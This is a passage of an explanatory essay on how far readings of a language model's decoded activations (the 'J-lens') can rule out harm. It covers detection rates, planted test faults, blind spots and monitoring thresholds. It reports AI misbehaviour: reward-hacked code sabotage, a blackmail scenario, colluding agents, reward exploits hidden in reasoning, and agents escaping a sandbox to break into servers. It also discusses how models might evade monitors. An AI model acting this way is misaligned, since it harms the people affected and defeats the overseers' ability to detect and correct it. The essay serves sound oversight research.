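The first number is a share of variance, which is a poor measure of how much a concept affects behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with 90 two-step questions. For the unspoken concept in each question, they built a probe without using the J-lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10 to 15% of the probe's variance. They then swapped one concept for another along each part separately.

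| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed to match the new concept |
|---|---|
| The J-space part | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The smaller part had more than twice the effect of the larger one. The last row shows that most of the remainder's effect depended on later layers writing the new concept back into the J-space.

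The second number gives every feature equal weight, so a feature for section headings counts as much as one for deception. If a dictionary has 1,000 features, of which 150 are readable and five matter for safety, the 150 could include all five or none. The result also depends on where the researchers put the cut-off and on how well the autoencoder's features match the concepts the model uses.

For the same reasons, these numbers are not reassuring. To measure what share of harmful content is visible, researchers would have to start with a list of harmful behaviours and count how many the lens reveals.

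### Whether a bad habit could bypass the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that if training rewarded a harmful behaviour often enough, the model might learn to produce it automatically, as it already does when breaking lines at the right width. Several well-practised computations in their experiments didn't depend on the J-space, so such a behaviour might not either. This is one of their reasons for not claiming that monitoring the J-space is enough.

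This is a hypothesis, and its weakest step is comparing harmful behaviour to line-breaking. Line-breaking is nearly the same small computation in every text, and training includes a huge number of examples of it. To hide a false invoice, a model has to recognize that the invoice is false, and the clues will differ between sets of accounts. That recognition may stay readable even if what the model does next is automatic. But an honest model would also recognize the false invoice, so finding "fraud" in the decoded activations wouldn't show whether the model was honest.

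The hypothesis is more plausible for harms that a model can cause without recognizing much. Examples might include agreeing with whatever a user says, leaving the same security check out of a common type of program, or scoring job applications in a biased way.

The coding model described earlier provides some evidence against the hypothesis, because deception-related words became more common in its readouts after reinforcement learning rewarded it for cheating. If practice quickly moved a behaviour out of the J-space, those words should have become rarer. However, this was only one model, and much more training might have had a different effect. Safety training later made the words less common, while the model continued to misbehave as an agent. That could be an early sign that the behaviour was starting to occur without the words, or it could just mean that the safety training partly worked.

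A better test would follow one harmful behaviour through training. Researchers could reward a model for leaving false invoices out of a ledger and save copies of the model at regular intervals. They would measure how often each copy leaves out a false invoice, how often fraud-related words appear in its readouts, and how often it still leaves out the invoice after they remove those words from its activations. If the habit hypothesis is right, the model will keep leaving out invoices as the words become rarer, and removing the words will eventually make no difference. If removing them still prevents the omissions after long training, the hypothesis is wrong for this behaviour.

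The test would need two controls. A second model, trained for just as long on honest bookkeeping, would show whether the words become rarer simply because the task is familiar. A probe trained on the known cases would show whether the activations still contain information about the omission once the lens no longer shows it. Giving the final model receipts in an unfamiliar format would also be useful, because the words may return if the model again has to work out what to do.

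A cheaper first step would be to remove the deception-related words from the existing coding model and see whether it still writes sabotaged code.

In the line-breaking experiment, the count appeared in the readouts once the task required it. Asking the model "Does the ledger include every invoice?" might similarly make a hidden omission readable, and a reviewer could try this now. But the question changes what the model is computing, so a hit would show only that the model can represent the omission when asked, not that it did so in the original run. The question might also make "missing" or "fraud" appear in an honest model's readouts, so the reviewer would have to ask an honest model the same question and compare the two.

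### The argument that planning must be readable

Harm that requires a new plan is the most worrying kind, and there is a good argument that it should be readable. A habit can have its own fixed route through the model because the same situation recurs, but a new plan can't, since it combines facts the model may never have seen together. In the blackmail test, for example, the affair and the shutdown come up in different emails. To turn them into a threat, the model needs to hold both in a form that many of its parts can use, and the J-space appears to be such a form. In the middle layers, the next layer's MLP responds up to about ten times as strongly to a J-lens vector as to a random direction.

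The exchange experiments also support this argument, since exchanging the unspoken concept redirected 70% of two-step answers on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Exchanges also work in longer calculations, such as the earlier (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the first step's result, 21, with 63 inside the model, its top answer became 133 (63 × 2 + 7). When they instead replaced the second step's result, 42, with 63, the top answer became 70 (63 + 7). The same number led to different answers because the model had different steps left to carry out.

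Plans for later words can also be readable. When Claude was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "night", "fight" appeared in the readout at the start of the second line, which Claude ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "the morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme influenced the word before it.

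So a concept's absence from the readout should be stronger evidence against a newly devised plan than against a habit. How much stronger is hard to say, partly because of how the researchers chose their prompts. In the two-step experiment, every unspoken concept was a single token, and they first confirmed that it appeared in the readout. The 70% therefore estimates how often the model uses a concept that the lens has shown. To interpret an absence, a reviewer needs to know how often the lens misses a concept the model is using, and the experiment can't measure this because it excluded concepts the lens had missed. The suppression experiment has the same limitation because it used the same 50 questions.

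The 30% of trials that failed don't give a miss rate either. Some of the edits may have been too weak. In the related experiment with one exchange across many questions, doubling the edit's strength raised successes from 76 to 101 out of 192. In other cases, the model may have stored the concept in a form that the single-word vector only partly matched, or reached the answer without using the concept.

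Some reasoning seems to bypass the J-space. In that experiment, exchanging one country for another worked in 42 of 48 trials at normal strength, but exchanging one number word for another failed in all 48. The model may do simple arithmetic outside the J-space, or it may represent small numbers in a way that doesn't match the lens. In the longer calculation, replacing the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect on the answer, which suggests the model did the first addition outside the J-space, although the later steps went through it.

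A harmful plan could be partly hidden in the same way. While the model in the accounts example decides what to do with the false invoice, its readouts might contain "ledger", "audit" and "deadline" but nothing about leaving the invoice out. The reviewer would then see evidence of planning but not what made the plan harmful.

A reviewer's reasoning can also become circular. Gurnee and colleagues say that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space. If a reviewer adopts that definition, deliberate planning goes through the J-space by definition, and any harm that the search misses counts as automatic. The reviewer therefore needs a way to recognize planning without the lens. They could, for example, change the details of the scenario and see whether the harmful behaviour adapts. A model that finds a new way to hide an invoice when the ledger has a different layout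 is probably doing more than following a fixed routine.

A model might also come to hide content from a monitor. Finding no harmful concepts in its decoded activations would then be weaker evidence that harm is absent, especially for planned harm, where this evidence is otherwise strongest.

When a search finds nothing, the chance of a harmful plan can fall much more than the chance of a harmful habit. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reviewer gives a transcript a 1% chance of containing harm, split equally between plans and habits. The search catches 60% of the plans but only 5% of the habits, and it flags 0.2% of harmless transcripts. If the search doesn't flag the transcript, the chance of a harmful plan falls from 0.5% to about 0.2%, while the chance of a harmful habit only falls from 0.5% to about 0.48%. The total chance of harm is then about 0.68%, and habits make up 70%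 of it.

The equal split wouldn't suit every model. An agent that has access to a company's email and faces a new situation every day has more opportunities to make a harmful plan. A bookkeeping model does much the same job thousands of times, so a harmful habit is the bigger concern. A habit that shows up often is also easier to catch without a decoder, because the company can check the model's ledger against the invoices it was given.

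## Estimating the miss rate and adding up clean readings

The 60% and 5% detection rates in the example of plans and habits were invented. To estimate real rates, a reviewer has to run the search on transcripts known to contain the harm and count how often it finds anything.

### Planting known cases

Since known cases are rarely available, the reviewer usually has to create some. For the bookkeeping model, they could put a false invoice in the files and instruct the model to leave it out of the ledger, or fine-tune a copy to do so. They would then check each ledger and keep only the transcripts in which the invoice is missing.

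The reviewer should fix the watch-list, layers, positions and rank threshold beforehand, using separate practice cases. If they keep adding words until the search catches the planted cases, the list will fit those transcripts better than new ones, and the measured sensitivity will be too high. It also helps to mix in transcripts with a genuine invoice, so that the reviewer can measure the false-alarm rate in the same run, and to hide which transcripts are which from whoever judges the hits.

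Suppose the search produces a hit in 8 of 20 planted cases. The best estimate of the sensitivity is 40%, but 20 cases leave a lot of uncertainty. A Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions from small samples, collects the values of the true sensitivity that fit the count reasonably well:

$$\frac{\hat{s} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{s}(1-\hat{s})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

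Here $\hat{s}$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of cases, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 8 hits in 20 cases, the interval runs from about 22% to 61%, so the search might miss anywhere from about 39% to 78% of harmful transcripts. With 80 hits in 200 cases, the interval would narrow to about 33% to 47%. With no hits in 20 cases, it would run from zero to about 16%.

The formula assumes the cases are independent. Twenty transcripts from one fine-tuned copy that always hides invoices in the same way are closer to one case than twenty, because whatever makes the decoder miss the fault once will probably make it miss the fault again.

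### Twenty models with a secret word

An experiment with secret words gives an idea of how large this effect can be. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues fine-tuned 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the game Taboo. Each copy gives hints about one secret word without saying it. The word doesn't appear in the training conversations or the prompt, so each copy has to infer it from the hints it is trained to give.

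The researchers gave each model the same ten prompts and applied the logit lens at layer 32 while it answered. They averaged each word's probability over the response, excluded words the model had written, and took the top one or top five words as guesses.

| | Top word only | Top five words |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in which the lens found the secret | 33 of 200 (16.5%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Models whose secret it found at least once | 7 of 20 (35%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
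| Expected share of models if responses were independent | 84% | 99% |

The last row is calculated from the first. If every response had an independent 16.5% chance of success, the lens would fail ten times in a row on only about 16% of models. It failed ten times in a row on 13 models, or 65% of them, and succeeded on nearly half of the responses from the other seven. So the misses were concentrated in particular models, and a reviewer studying one of those 13 would have gained little from repeating the search.

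The interval therefore has to be based on the number of faults rather than the number of transcripts. Someone facing a new model with a new secret wants to know whether ten prompts will reveal it. They did so in 7 of 20 cases, which gives an interval from 18% to 57%. Treating the 200 responses as independent gives a sensitivity between 12% and 22%, which makes the evidence look more precise than it is. Testing twenty different faults with a few transcripts each is much better than testing one fault with a hundred transcripts.

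These numbers apply to the logit lens at a single layer, which Cywiński and colleagues chose because the secret often appeared there. Some of the missing words might have been visible at other layers or through the J-lens.

### Why planted faults may be easier to find

A natural fault may be harder to detect than a planted one, because the training that plants a fault can leave unusual traces. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three kinds of model. One had a secret word, another followed encoded hidden instructions, and the third had information about the user's gender but denied having it. A small auditor model then tried to guess each secret. Readouts on ordinary prompts usually helped the auditor when they came from the trained models but mostly didn't when they came from the original models, which had no secret, so the useful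 signal came from the training.

However, in an earlier draft, the researchers had trained the secret-word and gender models only on conversations connected to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made the logit lens "unrealistically effective" at finding the word. They corrected this in the final version by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

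Any test that relies on narrow fine-tuning could have this problem. A copy of the bookkeeping model trained only on hidden invoices might have "fraud" in its readouts even when asked about the weather. The model that had "reward" and "bias" in its readouts for 17 times 23 went through much more elaborate training, but some of its signal could have a similar origin.

Sensitivity also depends on whether the prompt makes the model use the secret. When Cywiński and colleagues asked for the secret directly, the models could refuse without using it, and the researchers say it was represented internally in only a fraction of those responses. They also expect secrets that arise naturally over several stages of training to be more spread out inside the model and harder to find.

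Planting a fault through instructions has a different drawback. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash play all four agents in a series of group tasks. In half the runs, two agents had private instructions to work together against the task. Just before each of these agents replied, the researchers checked whether any word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse was in the top ten of the J-lens readout at any of 20 middle layers. They found such a word in 86 of 100 colluding agents, and in 33 of 100 when the same agents had honest instructions.

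A sensitivity of 86% is high, but these agents had just read an instruction to collude, and naming a concept in a prompt is often enough to put it in the readout. A model that started colluding by itself would have no such instruction to read. Words for remorse may be less affected, since an instruction to collude is unlikely to mention it. They appeared in 51 of the colluding agents and only 3 of the honest ones. (With all three groups of words, the sensitivity and false-alarm rate add up to more than 100%, so in this test a silence was stronger evidence than a hit.)

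The study also shows why a reviewer shouldn't use a sensitivity measured on another model. Molinari and Bettineschi had four models read the same transcripts and scored each run by the collusion-related words in the J-space. They measured performance by AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the main set of tasks, the AUROC was 0.984 with Llama 3.3 70B, 0.853 with Qwen3 32B, 0.746 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.395, no better than guessing, with GPT-OSS-20B.

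The cases may also be too obvious. Sim and Park found that easy prompts with tell-tale words dominate the average scores of classifiers for unsafe prompts. On a harder set, chosen before they compared the methods, every method's AUROC fell by roughly 0.07. A planted invoice marked "FAKE" would inflate the estimated sensitivity in the same way.

### Whether the planted cases contain the right harm

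If the harm is deception, it can be unclear whether a planted case contains it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. The paper defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Applying that label requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

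One of their examples comes from MASK, a set of prompts for testing whether models lie. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it described its own posture and voice as a novel would, which suggests it was writing a character who lies rather than trying to deceive anyone. When the researchers asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, most of the models rated most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Smith and colleagues point out that the question itself may have biased the models toward judging prompts implausible.

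Contradictory answers from a model don't prove that it lied, either. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. With the MASK characters, asking it to stop role-playing almost always worked, so the researchers think the Qwen prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, a search that found no sign of deception in those transcripts would be correct, and counting those results as misses would make the estimated sensitivity too low.

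Tests on models trained to misbehave on a trigger could have the opposite problem and underestimate how well the search detects a deliberate plan. Such a model may be following a reflex without aiming to mislead anyone, and Smith and colleagues say that a detector could catch every case of strategic deception and still fail on reflexes. Prompts and narrow training probably make most planted cases easier to detect, but they may make some harder.

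Another option is to use transcripts in which the model states its deceptive intentions in its written reasoning. Such transcripts usually have clear labels, but they cover only deception that a reviewer could have found by reading the text. The main reason to decode activations is to find what the text leaves out.

The labelling problem is smaller when a reviewer can define the harm by what the model did. For example, a reviewer can check whether a ledger includes an invoice without deciding what the model believed. They could measure the sensitivity for missing invoices this way and use it only for claims about missing invoices. They should also give separate figures for cases planted by instruction, cases planted by fine-tuning, and any natural cases they have. If the figures differ, the lowest is the safest to use when interpreting a clean record.

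### What no hits in 10,000 transcripts rules out

A clean record puts an upper limit on how common hits are. If a share $h$ of all transcripts would produce a hit, the chance of seeing none in $N$ independent transcripts is $(1-h)^N$. The 95% limit is the value of $h$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-h)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

For 10,000 transcripts, the limit is about 0.03%. This is a limit on hits, though, and the reviewer wants one on harm. If a share $r$ of transcripts is harmful and the search catches a share $s$ of those, then at least $rs$ of all transcripts produce a hit. So $r$ can't be more than $h/s$:

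$$r \le \frac{3}{Ns}$$

| Sensitivity | Upper limit on the share of harmful transcripts | Equivalent number in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 0.05% | 5 |
| 40% | 0.075% | 7 or 8 |
| 22% | 0.14% | 14 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 60 |
| 0% | None | Any number |

The first three rows use the two ends and the middle of the interval from the planted test. The 22% row is the one to report, because it allows for the small number of planted cases. Either of the two limits behind it can be wrong, so the overall confidence is at least 92.5%, rather than the usual 95%. If the search can't detect the harm at all, no number of clean transcripts gives a limit.

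The bookkeeping audit had 800 clean transcripts and 14 hits in 20 known cases. Those hits came from someone else's fraud, so the formula can't use 70% as the sensitivity for fraud by the model itself.

The 10,000 transcripts also need to be independent. If a company generated them from 200 templates by changing names and amounts, the effective sample size could be closer to 200. The limit on hits would then be 1.5% instead of 0.03%, and the limit on harm at 40% sensitivity would be almost 4%. The result also applies only to the kind of transcript the reviewer sampled, so it doesn't cover prompts containing an unknown trigger.

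A completely clean record can also be suspicious. The strict search from earlier flags 0.2% of harmless transcripts, so 10,000 harmless transcripts should produce about 20 hits. The chance of getting none is roughly 1 in 500 million. A reviewer who sees no hits should first check that the search was running properly.

A large record will usually be clean only because someone has reviewed and dismissed every hit. The relevant sensitivity is then the chance that a harmful transcript produces a hit and the reviewer doesn't dismiss it. If the search catches 40% of harmful transcripts and the reviewer wrongly dismisses a quarter of those, the sensitivity falls to 30% and the limit rises from 0.075% to 0.1%. A planted test should therefore include the review.

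### The limit set by blind spots

The bound concerns how often harm occurs in transcripts like those reviewed. A reviewer may instead want to know whether the model has a harmful disposition. If one clean reading slightly lowers the odds that it does, it seems natural to multiply the effects of ten such readings and conclude that together they lower the odds a lot.

Suppose the reviewer starts with a 5% probability that the model has the disposition, and that each reading of such a model has a 40% chance of producing a hit. For simplicity, suppose also that follow-up removes every false alarm, so a model without the disposition always has a clean record. If the readings are independent, the chance that a model with the disposition produces no hits in ten readings is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. Ten clean readings therefore lower the probability that the model has the disposition from 5% to about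 0.03%.

Now suppose there is a chance $q$ that the decoder is blind to this disposition, so that no reading will ever reveal it. If it isn't blind, each reading has a chance $s'$ of a hit. The chance of $n$ clean readings from a model with the disposition is

$$P(n \text{ clean} \mid \text{disposition}) = q + (1-q)(1-s')^n$$

As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks to zero, but $q$ doesn't change. With a prior probability $p$ of the disposition, Bayes' rule gives the probability that remains after endless clean readings:

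$$\frac{pq}{pq + 1 - p}$$

For $p$ = 5% and $q$ = 30%, this is $0.015/0.965$, or about 1.6%. The table compares the two calculations, with $s'$ set to 57% so that the chance of a hit on the first reading is 40% in both.

| Clean readings | Probability of the disposition if readings are independent | Probability with a 30% chance of blindness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 2.2% |
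| 5 | 0.41% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 1.6% |

The two models of the situation give the same estimate after one reading, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 50 after ten. The first five readings provide nearly everything the reviewer can learn from this search.

The readings are not independent, even once we know that the model has the disposition, because they all use the same decoder. A miss on the first reading makes it more likely that the decoder is blind, and therefore that the second reading will miss too. The 40% miss rate is still correct as an average over many possible faults, but it does not apply independently to each new transcript.

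No number of clean readings can lower the odds of the disposition below $q$ times their starting value. If $q$ is 30%, even endless clean readings are weaker evidence than a single one from a search that reliably catches 80% of cases, which multiplies the odds by 0.2.

The secret-word models give a rough sense of how large $q$ might be. With only the top word as a guess, the lens never found the secret in ten attempts on 13 of 20 models. If $q$ were 65%, even endless clean readings would lower a 5% probability only to 3.3%. With the top five words as guesses, the share falls to 25% and the limit to 1.3%. Some of those secrets would probably have appeared with more prompts, so these shares likely overstate how often the lens is truly blind to that kind of fault. Nobody has measured $q$ for natural faults of an unknown kind.

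The same formula covers any cause of missed detections that the readings share. If the watch-list used for every transcript lacks the right word, or no prompt includes the trigger, the effect on the calculation is the same as if the decoder couldn't detect the harm. Those two problems are easier to fix than a harm that never takes a readable form, but more readings with the same settings won't fix any of them.

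### What a second decoder adds

A second decoder can lower the limit if it isn't always blind to the same faults as the first. The limit depends on the chance that both are blind. If each independently has a 30% chance of being blind, both are blind 9% of the time, and endless clean readings from the two lower the 5% probability to about 0.5%. If they are always blind to the same faults, the limit stays at 1.6% however many transcripts both decoders read.

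Two decoders' separate success rates don't show how much their findings overlap. In the study of 20 secret words, a sparse autoencoder, like the logit lens, found the secret at least once in 7 of the 20 models when allowed one guess per response. Together, the two could have found anywhere from 7 to 14 secrets. A reviewer needs to run both decoders on the same planted cases and count the cases that one missed and the other caught.

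Researchers can compare two decoders even when there are no known cases. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues did this for silent test-awareness, where a model recognizes a test without mentioning it. They used the start of every assistant turn in a collection of Claude Opus 4.6 audit transcripts, about 94,000 positions. At each position, a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) described the activation, and a language model checked the description for a statement that the situation was a test. The language model flagged 198 positions, or 0.2%.

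The much simpler J-lens score was the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the readouts minus the average for a hundred unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". The researchers compared the two methods on all 198 flagged positions and 594 of the unflagged ones, and found an AUC of 0.853.

AUC is another name for AUROC, so a flagged position had a higher J-lens score than an unflagged one in about 85% of pairs. This figure doesn't depend on a cut-off or on the share of positions flagged, which was a quarter in the sample and 0.2% in the whole collection.

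But someone using the score to find test-awareness would need a cut-off, and the rarity of flagged positions would then matter a lot. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.853 would allow a cut-off that catches 58% of the flagged positions and 10% of the others. The NLA would have flagged about two-thirds of the positions above that cut-off in the sample, but only about 1% in the full 94,000, because 10% of the unflagged positions is more than 9,000. Other curves with the same AUC could give better or worse results.

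The AUC also measures agreement with the NLA, which may be wrong. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) say in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that they can't check the NLA's measurements of test-awareness against ground truth, because nobody can observe what the model believes. Suppose Opus 4.6 had silently recognized a test at 1,000 positions and both decoders had missed the same 800. Those 800 would be unflagged and have low scores, so they would count as agreement and could even raise the AUC.

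An NLA can also learn to write false descriptions that still let its second network rebuild the activation, so accurate rebuilding alone does not show that a description is correct. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on an open Qwen model. When training started from entirely implausible descriptions, the NLA rebuilt activations almost as accurately as usual, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs started from sensible summaries, and their errors tend to be in the details rather than the theme.

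A more useful check is to change something whose effect is roughly known. Gurnee and colleagues rewrote the prompts in 11 sets of evaluations to look more like real use, and the J-lens score fell in all 11, clearly in 8. When they pushed the model's activations towards "test" or "ordinary conversation", the score moved in the expected direction in all six evaluations they tested. But only 12 of 16 evaluations scored higher than real use in Anthropic's internal coding sessions. These results support a link between the score and test-awareness, although "fictional" might also become less prominent just because the rewritten text sounds less like fiction.

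Changing the prompt also helps test the disputed claim that Opus 4.6 took the user to be Russian before it reached the word "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. They also found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. So the model didn't need the word "vodka", and the J-lens investigator's "No" was probably a miss. The replacement doesn't show when the model settled on Russian, though, and it could have done so later in the message. The second decoder's output suggested what to test, but the evidence that it was right came from changing the prompt.

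Two decoders that read the same activations may both miss a harm that isn't in a readable form there. A method that doesn't use activations is less likely to fail for the same reason. In the study of 20 secret words, another language model that read only the hints guessed the secret at least once for 19 of the 20 models, far more than the logit lens. In the larger study, starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" revealed over 90% of the hidden instructions and user genders. This method mostly failed on the secret words, because training had strongly suppressed the English word, but worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

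## Which deployment decisions a decoding record can support

People review decoded activations to decide, for example, whether someone should read a flagged transcript or whether a company can stop checking its bookkeeping model's ledgers by hand. The decision depends on how likely the harm is and how bad each kind of mistake would be, but a decoding record is evidence only about the likelihood of harm.

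### The threshold for acting

Suppose that after the search a reviewer puts the probability of harm at $p$. Intervening when there is no harm costs $C$. Failing to intervene when there is harm costs $L$, which is the loss that the intervention would have prevented, minus the cost of intervening. The expected cost of intervening needlessly is then $(1-p)C$, and the expected cost of wrongly doing nothing is $pL$. Intervening is the better choice when

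$$pL > (1-p)C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If $L$ is 1,000 times $C$, the threshold is about 0.1%. The equivalent rule is to intervene when the odds of harm exceed $C/L$, which is 1 to 1,000 here.

The probabilities in two earlier results are well above this threshold. When 1 transcript in 10,000 was harmful, a hit raised the probability of harm to only 2%, but that is twenty times the threshold, so someone should read the transcript. Even an unlimited number of clean readings lowered the probability of a harmful disposition only from 5% to 1.6%. That is still sixteen times the threshold, so a company that has a safeguard against the disposition should keep it.

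Nobody will know the ratio of $L$ to $C$ exactly, but a rough estimate is enough for these two decisions. If $L$ is anywhere between 100 and 10,000 times $C$, the threshold is between 1% and 0.01%, and both decisions stay the same.

### When a hit or a silence changes the decision

Evidence changes a decision like this only if it moves the probability across the threshold. That requires a hit if the probability starts below the threshold, or the absence of a hit if it starts above.

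The "balanced" search from earlier shows the effect of costs most clearly, because a hit multiplies the odds by 9 and a silence divides them by 9. With the threshold at 0.1%:

| Probability before the search | After a hit | After a silence | Outcome that changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.45% | 0.006% | Hit |
| 0.5% | 4.3% | 0.06% | Silence |

Finding a harmful concept in a model's decoded activations and finding none can differ in practical importance even when they are equally strong evidence. The threshold for deployment depends on how bad it would be to release an unsafe model or withhold a safe one, and that threshold determines which finding matters to the decision.

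The two main uses of a decoding record, finding transcripts to review and arguing for the removal of a safeguard, tend to start on opposite sides of the threshold for action. Most transcripts in a mass search start well below the threshold for review, so the search is useful if its hits are informative. A safeguard usually exists because someone judged the harm likely enough to guard against. An argument for removing it therefore starts above the threshold and has to rely on the search finding no harmful concepts, which is the weaker kind of evidence in most of the searches described so far.

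To lower the probability of a harmful disposition from 5% to 0.1%, a clean record would have to divide the odds by about 53. However many clean readings there are, they can't lower the odds below $q$ times their starting value, where $q$ is the chance that the decoder is blind to the disposition. So $q$ would have to be under 2%, and it was 30% in the earlier example. A developer who hopes to drop a safeguard would therefore learn more from testing the decoder on many different faults than from running it on another million transcripts.

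A clean record can change the decision if another safeguard covers most of the same harm. Suppose the bookkeeping company also reconciles its ledgers with the bank every month, and this would catch 97% of the omissions that the hand check catches. Dropping the hand check would then let through only the other 3%, so $L$ falls from 1,000 times $C$ to 30 times $C$ and the threshold rises to 3.2%. The clean record that lowered the probability from 5% to 1.6% now brings it below the threshold. But the case for dropping the hand check depends mostly on the bank reconciliation, and the company would need evidence that the 97% is right.

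### What false hits cost

The right response to a hit depends on the losses that response would cause. For the developer with a million transcripts, 100 of them harmful, the strict search gives 40 correct hits and about 2,000 false ones. Suppose that reading a harmless transcript causes a loss of one unit, stopping a legitimate job a loss of 100, and missing a harmful transcript a loss of 1,000. For simplicity, suppose also that anyone who reads a harmful transcript recognizes it and can still prevent the damage.

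| Policy | Cost of acting on harmless transcripts | Loss from harm that continues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Read every transcript | about 1,000,000 | 0 | about 1,000,000 |
| Read every transcript with a hit | 2,000 | 60,000 | 62,000 |
| Stop every job with a hit | 200,000 | 60,000 | 260,000 |

Reading the hits is well worth it, but stopping every flagged job is worse than not searching at all. Stopping a job is justified only if the probability that it is harmful is above 100 in 1,100, or 9%, and a hit raises that probability only to 2%. If the reader finds something that is 50 times more likely in a harmful transcript than in a harmless one with a hit, the probability rises to about 50%, and stopping the job is clearly justified. A hit is therefore most useful as a first step, with more drastic responses following as the evidence gets stronger.

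OpenAI monitors its own agents in roughly this way, but its first stage uses activation probes, small classifiers that detect worrying patterns in a model's activations, instead of decoding the activations into words. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI designed these probes to catch as much as possible, accepting some false alarms. A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If this review raises suspicion, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the transcript with network logs before a human is alerted.

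The monitoring uses computing power even when it finds nothing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives an estimate of 20% on top of the computing cost of the activity it covers. According to the same article, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary is false. It makes sense for the default to change from continuing to stopping at that point, because the alert has already passed several stages, a pause does little harm compared with a breach, and waiting for certainty could take longer than the breach itself.

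OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag to the next stage. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a report in Spanish, explains that the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. Sampling unflagged activity is a way to estimate the miss rate without planting anything. In the million-transcript example, the strict search leaves 60 harmful transcripts among about 998,000 without a hit. A 5% sample would contain about three of them on average, and the reviewer could multiply the number found by 20 to estimate how many the search missed.

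The estimate would be rough, since a sample like this has about a 5% chance of containing none of the 60. It would also take almost 50,000 reviews, which is practical only for an automated reviewer. That reviewer looks at text and actions, so it would miss harm that shows up in neither.

NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends all traffic from its frontier reinforcement-learning runs, and from internal use of its coding agent Codex, directly to the second stage, without screening it with probes first. The lack of a probe alert therefore can't be a reason to skip the review of this traffic.

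The system's record so far is encouraging but short. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Diario TI notes that OpenAI had no active misalignment monitors in those evaluations, so the lack of an alert was not evidence about the agents' behavior. When OpenAI later replayed the incident with its new monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI did this reconstruction itself, and it strengthened the system because of this incident, so the system may well do better on this case than on the next one.

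A live case in September is better evidence. A model in a training run found a way to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. It is unclear how much the activation probes contributed, since the design OpenAI published in October does not use them for frontier training runs.

Penalizing a model for hits during training can also make a later absence of hits less informative. If a developer lowers the model's reward whenever a monitor flags it, the model could improve its reward by behaving better or by becoming harder to flag. OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their rewards while hiding this in their written reasoning, according to NDTV Profit. It therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a misalignment monitor flags a training sample. That evidence doesn't settle whether models would learn to keep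 concepts out of their decoded activations under similar pressure, but a developer who plans to rely on clean records has good reason to avoid that pressure.

### Flagging transcripts and certifying models

The people who built and reviewed the J-lens mostly recommend it for starting investigations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the readouts at scale to flag transcripts for review, because they take little compute and are easy to read. But they decline to claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough, or that every sophisticated plan must be represented there. They would give the lens a more important role only after further work on its limitations and on how much of a model's safety-relevant reasoning it covers.

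Anthropic sounds more confident in its summary for general readers, where it is optimistic that the lens can catch safety issues its monitoring would otherwise miss. The two statements are compatible, because a tool can catch problems that every other method misses and still miss most problems itself. Catching some of those problems is enough to justify adding the lens as a monitor, but a company would need to know how often the lens misses problems before relying on it to remove another monitor.

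In a commentary published alongside Dehaene and colleagues' commentary, Nanda recommends running the lens early in an investigation and treating its results as some evidence, but not conclusive. He expects many false positives, both from the method and from people misreading it, and wants data on how often they occur. He wouldn't be surprised if the lens didn't help in a given investigation. But he says almost no existing interpretability technique would meet a higher standard, and he still wants to use this one to audit Google's Gemini models.

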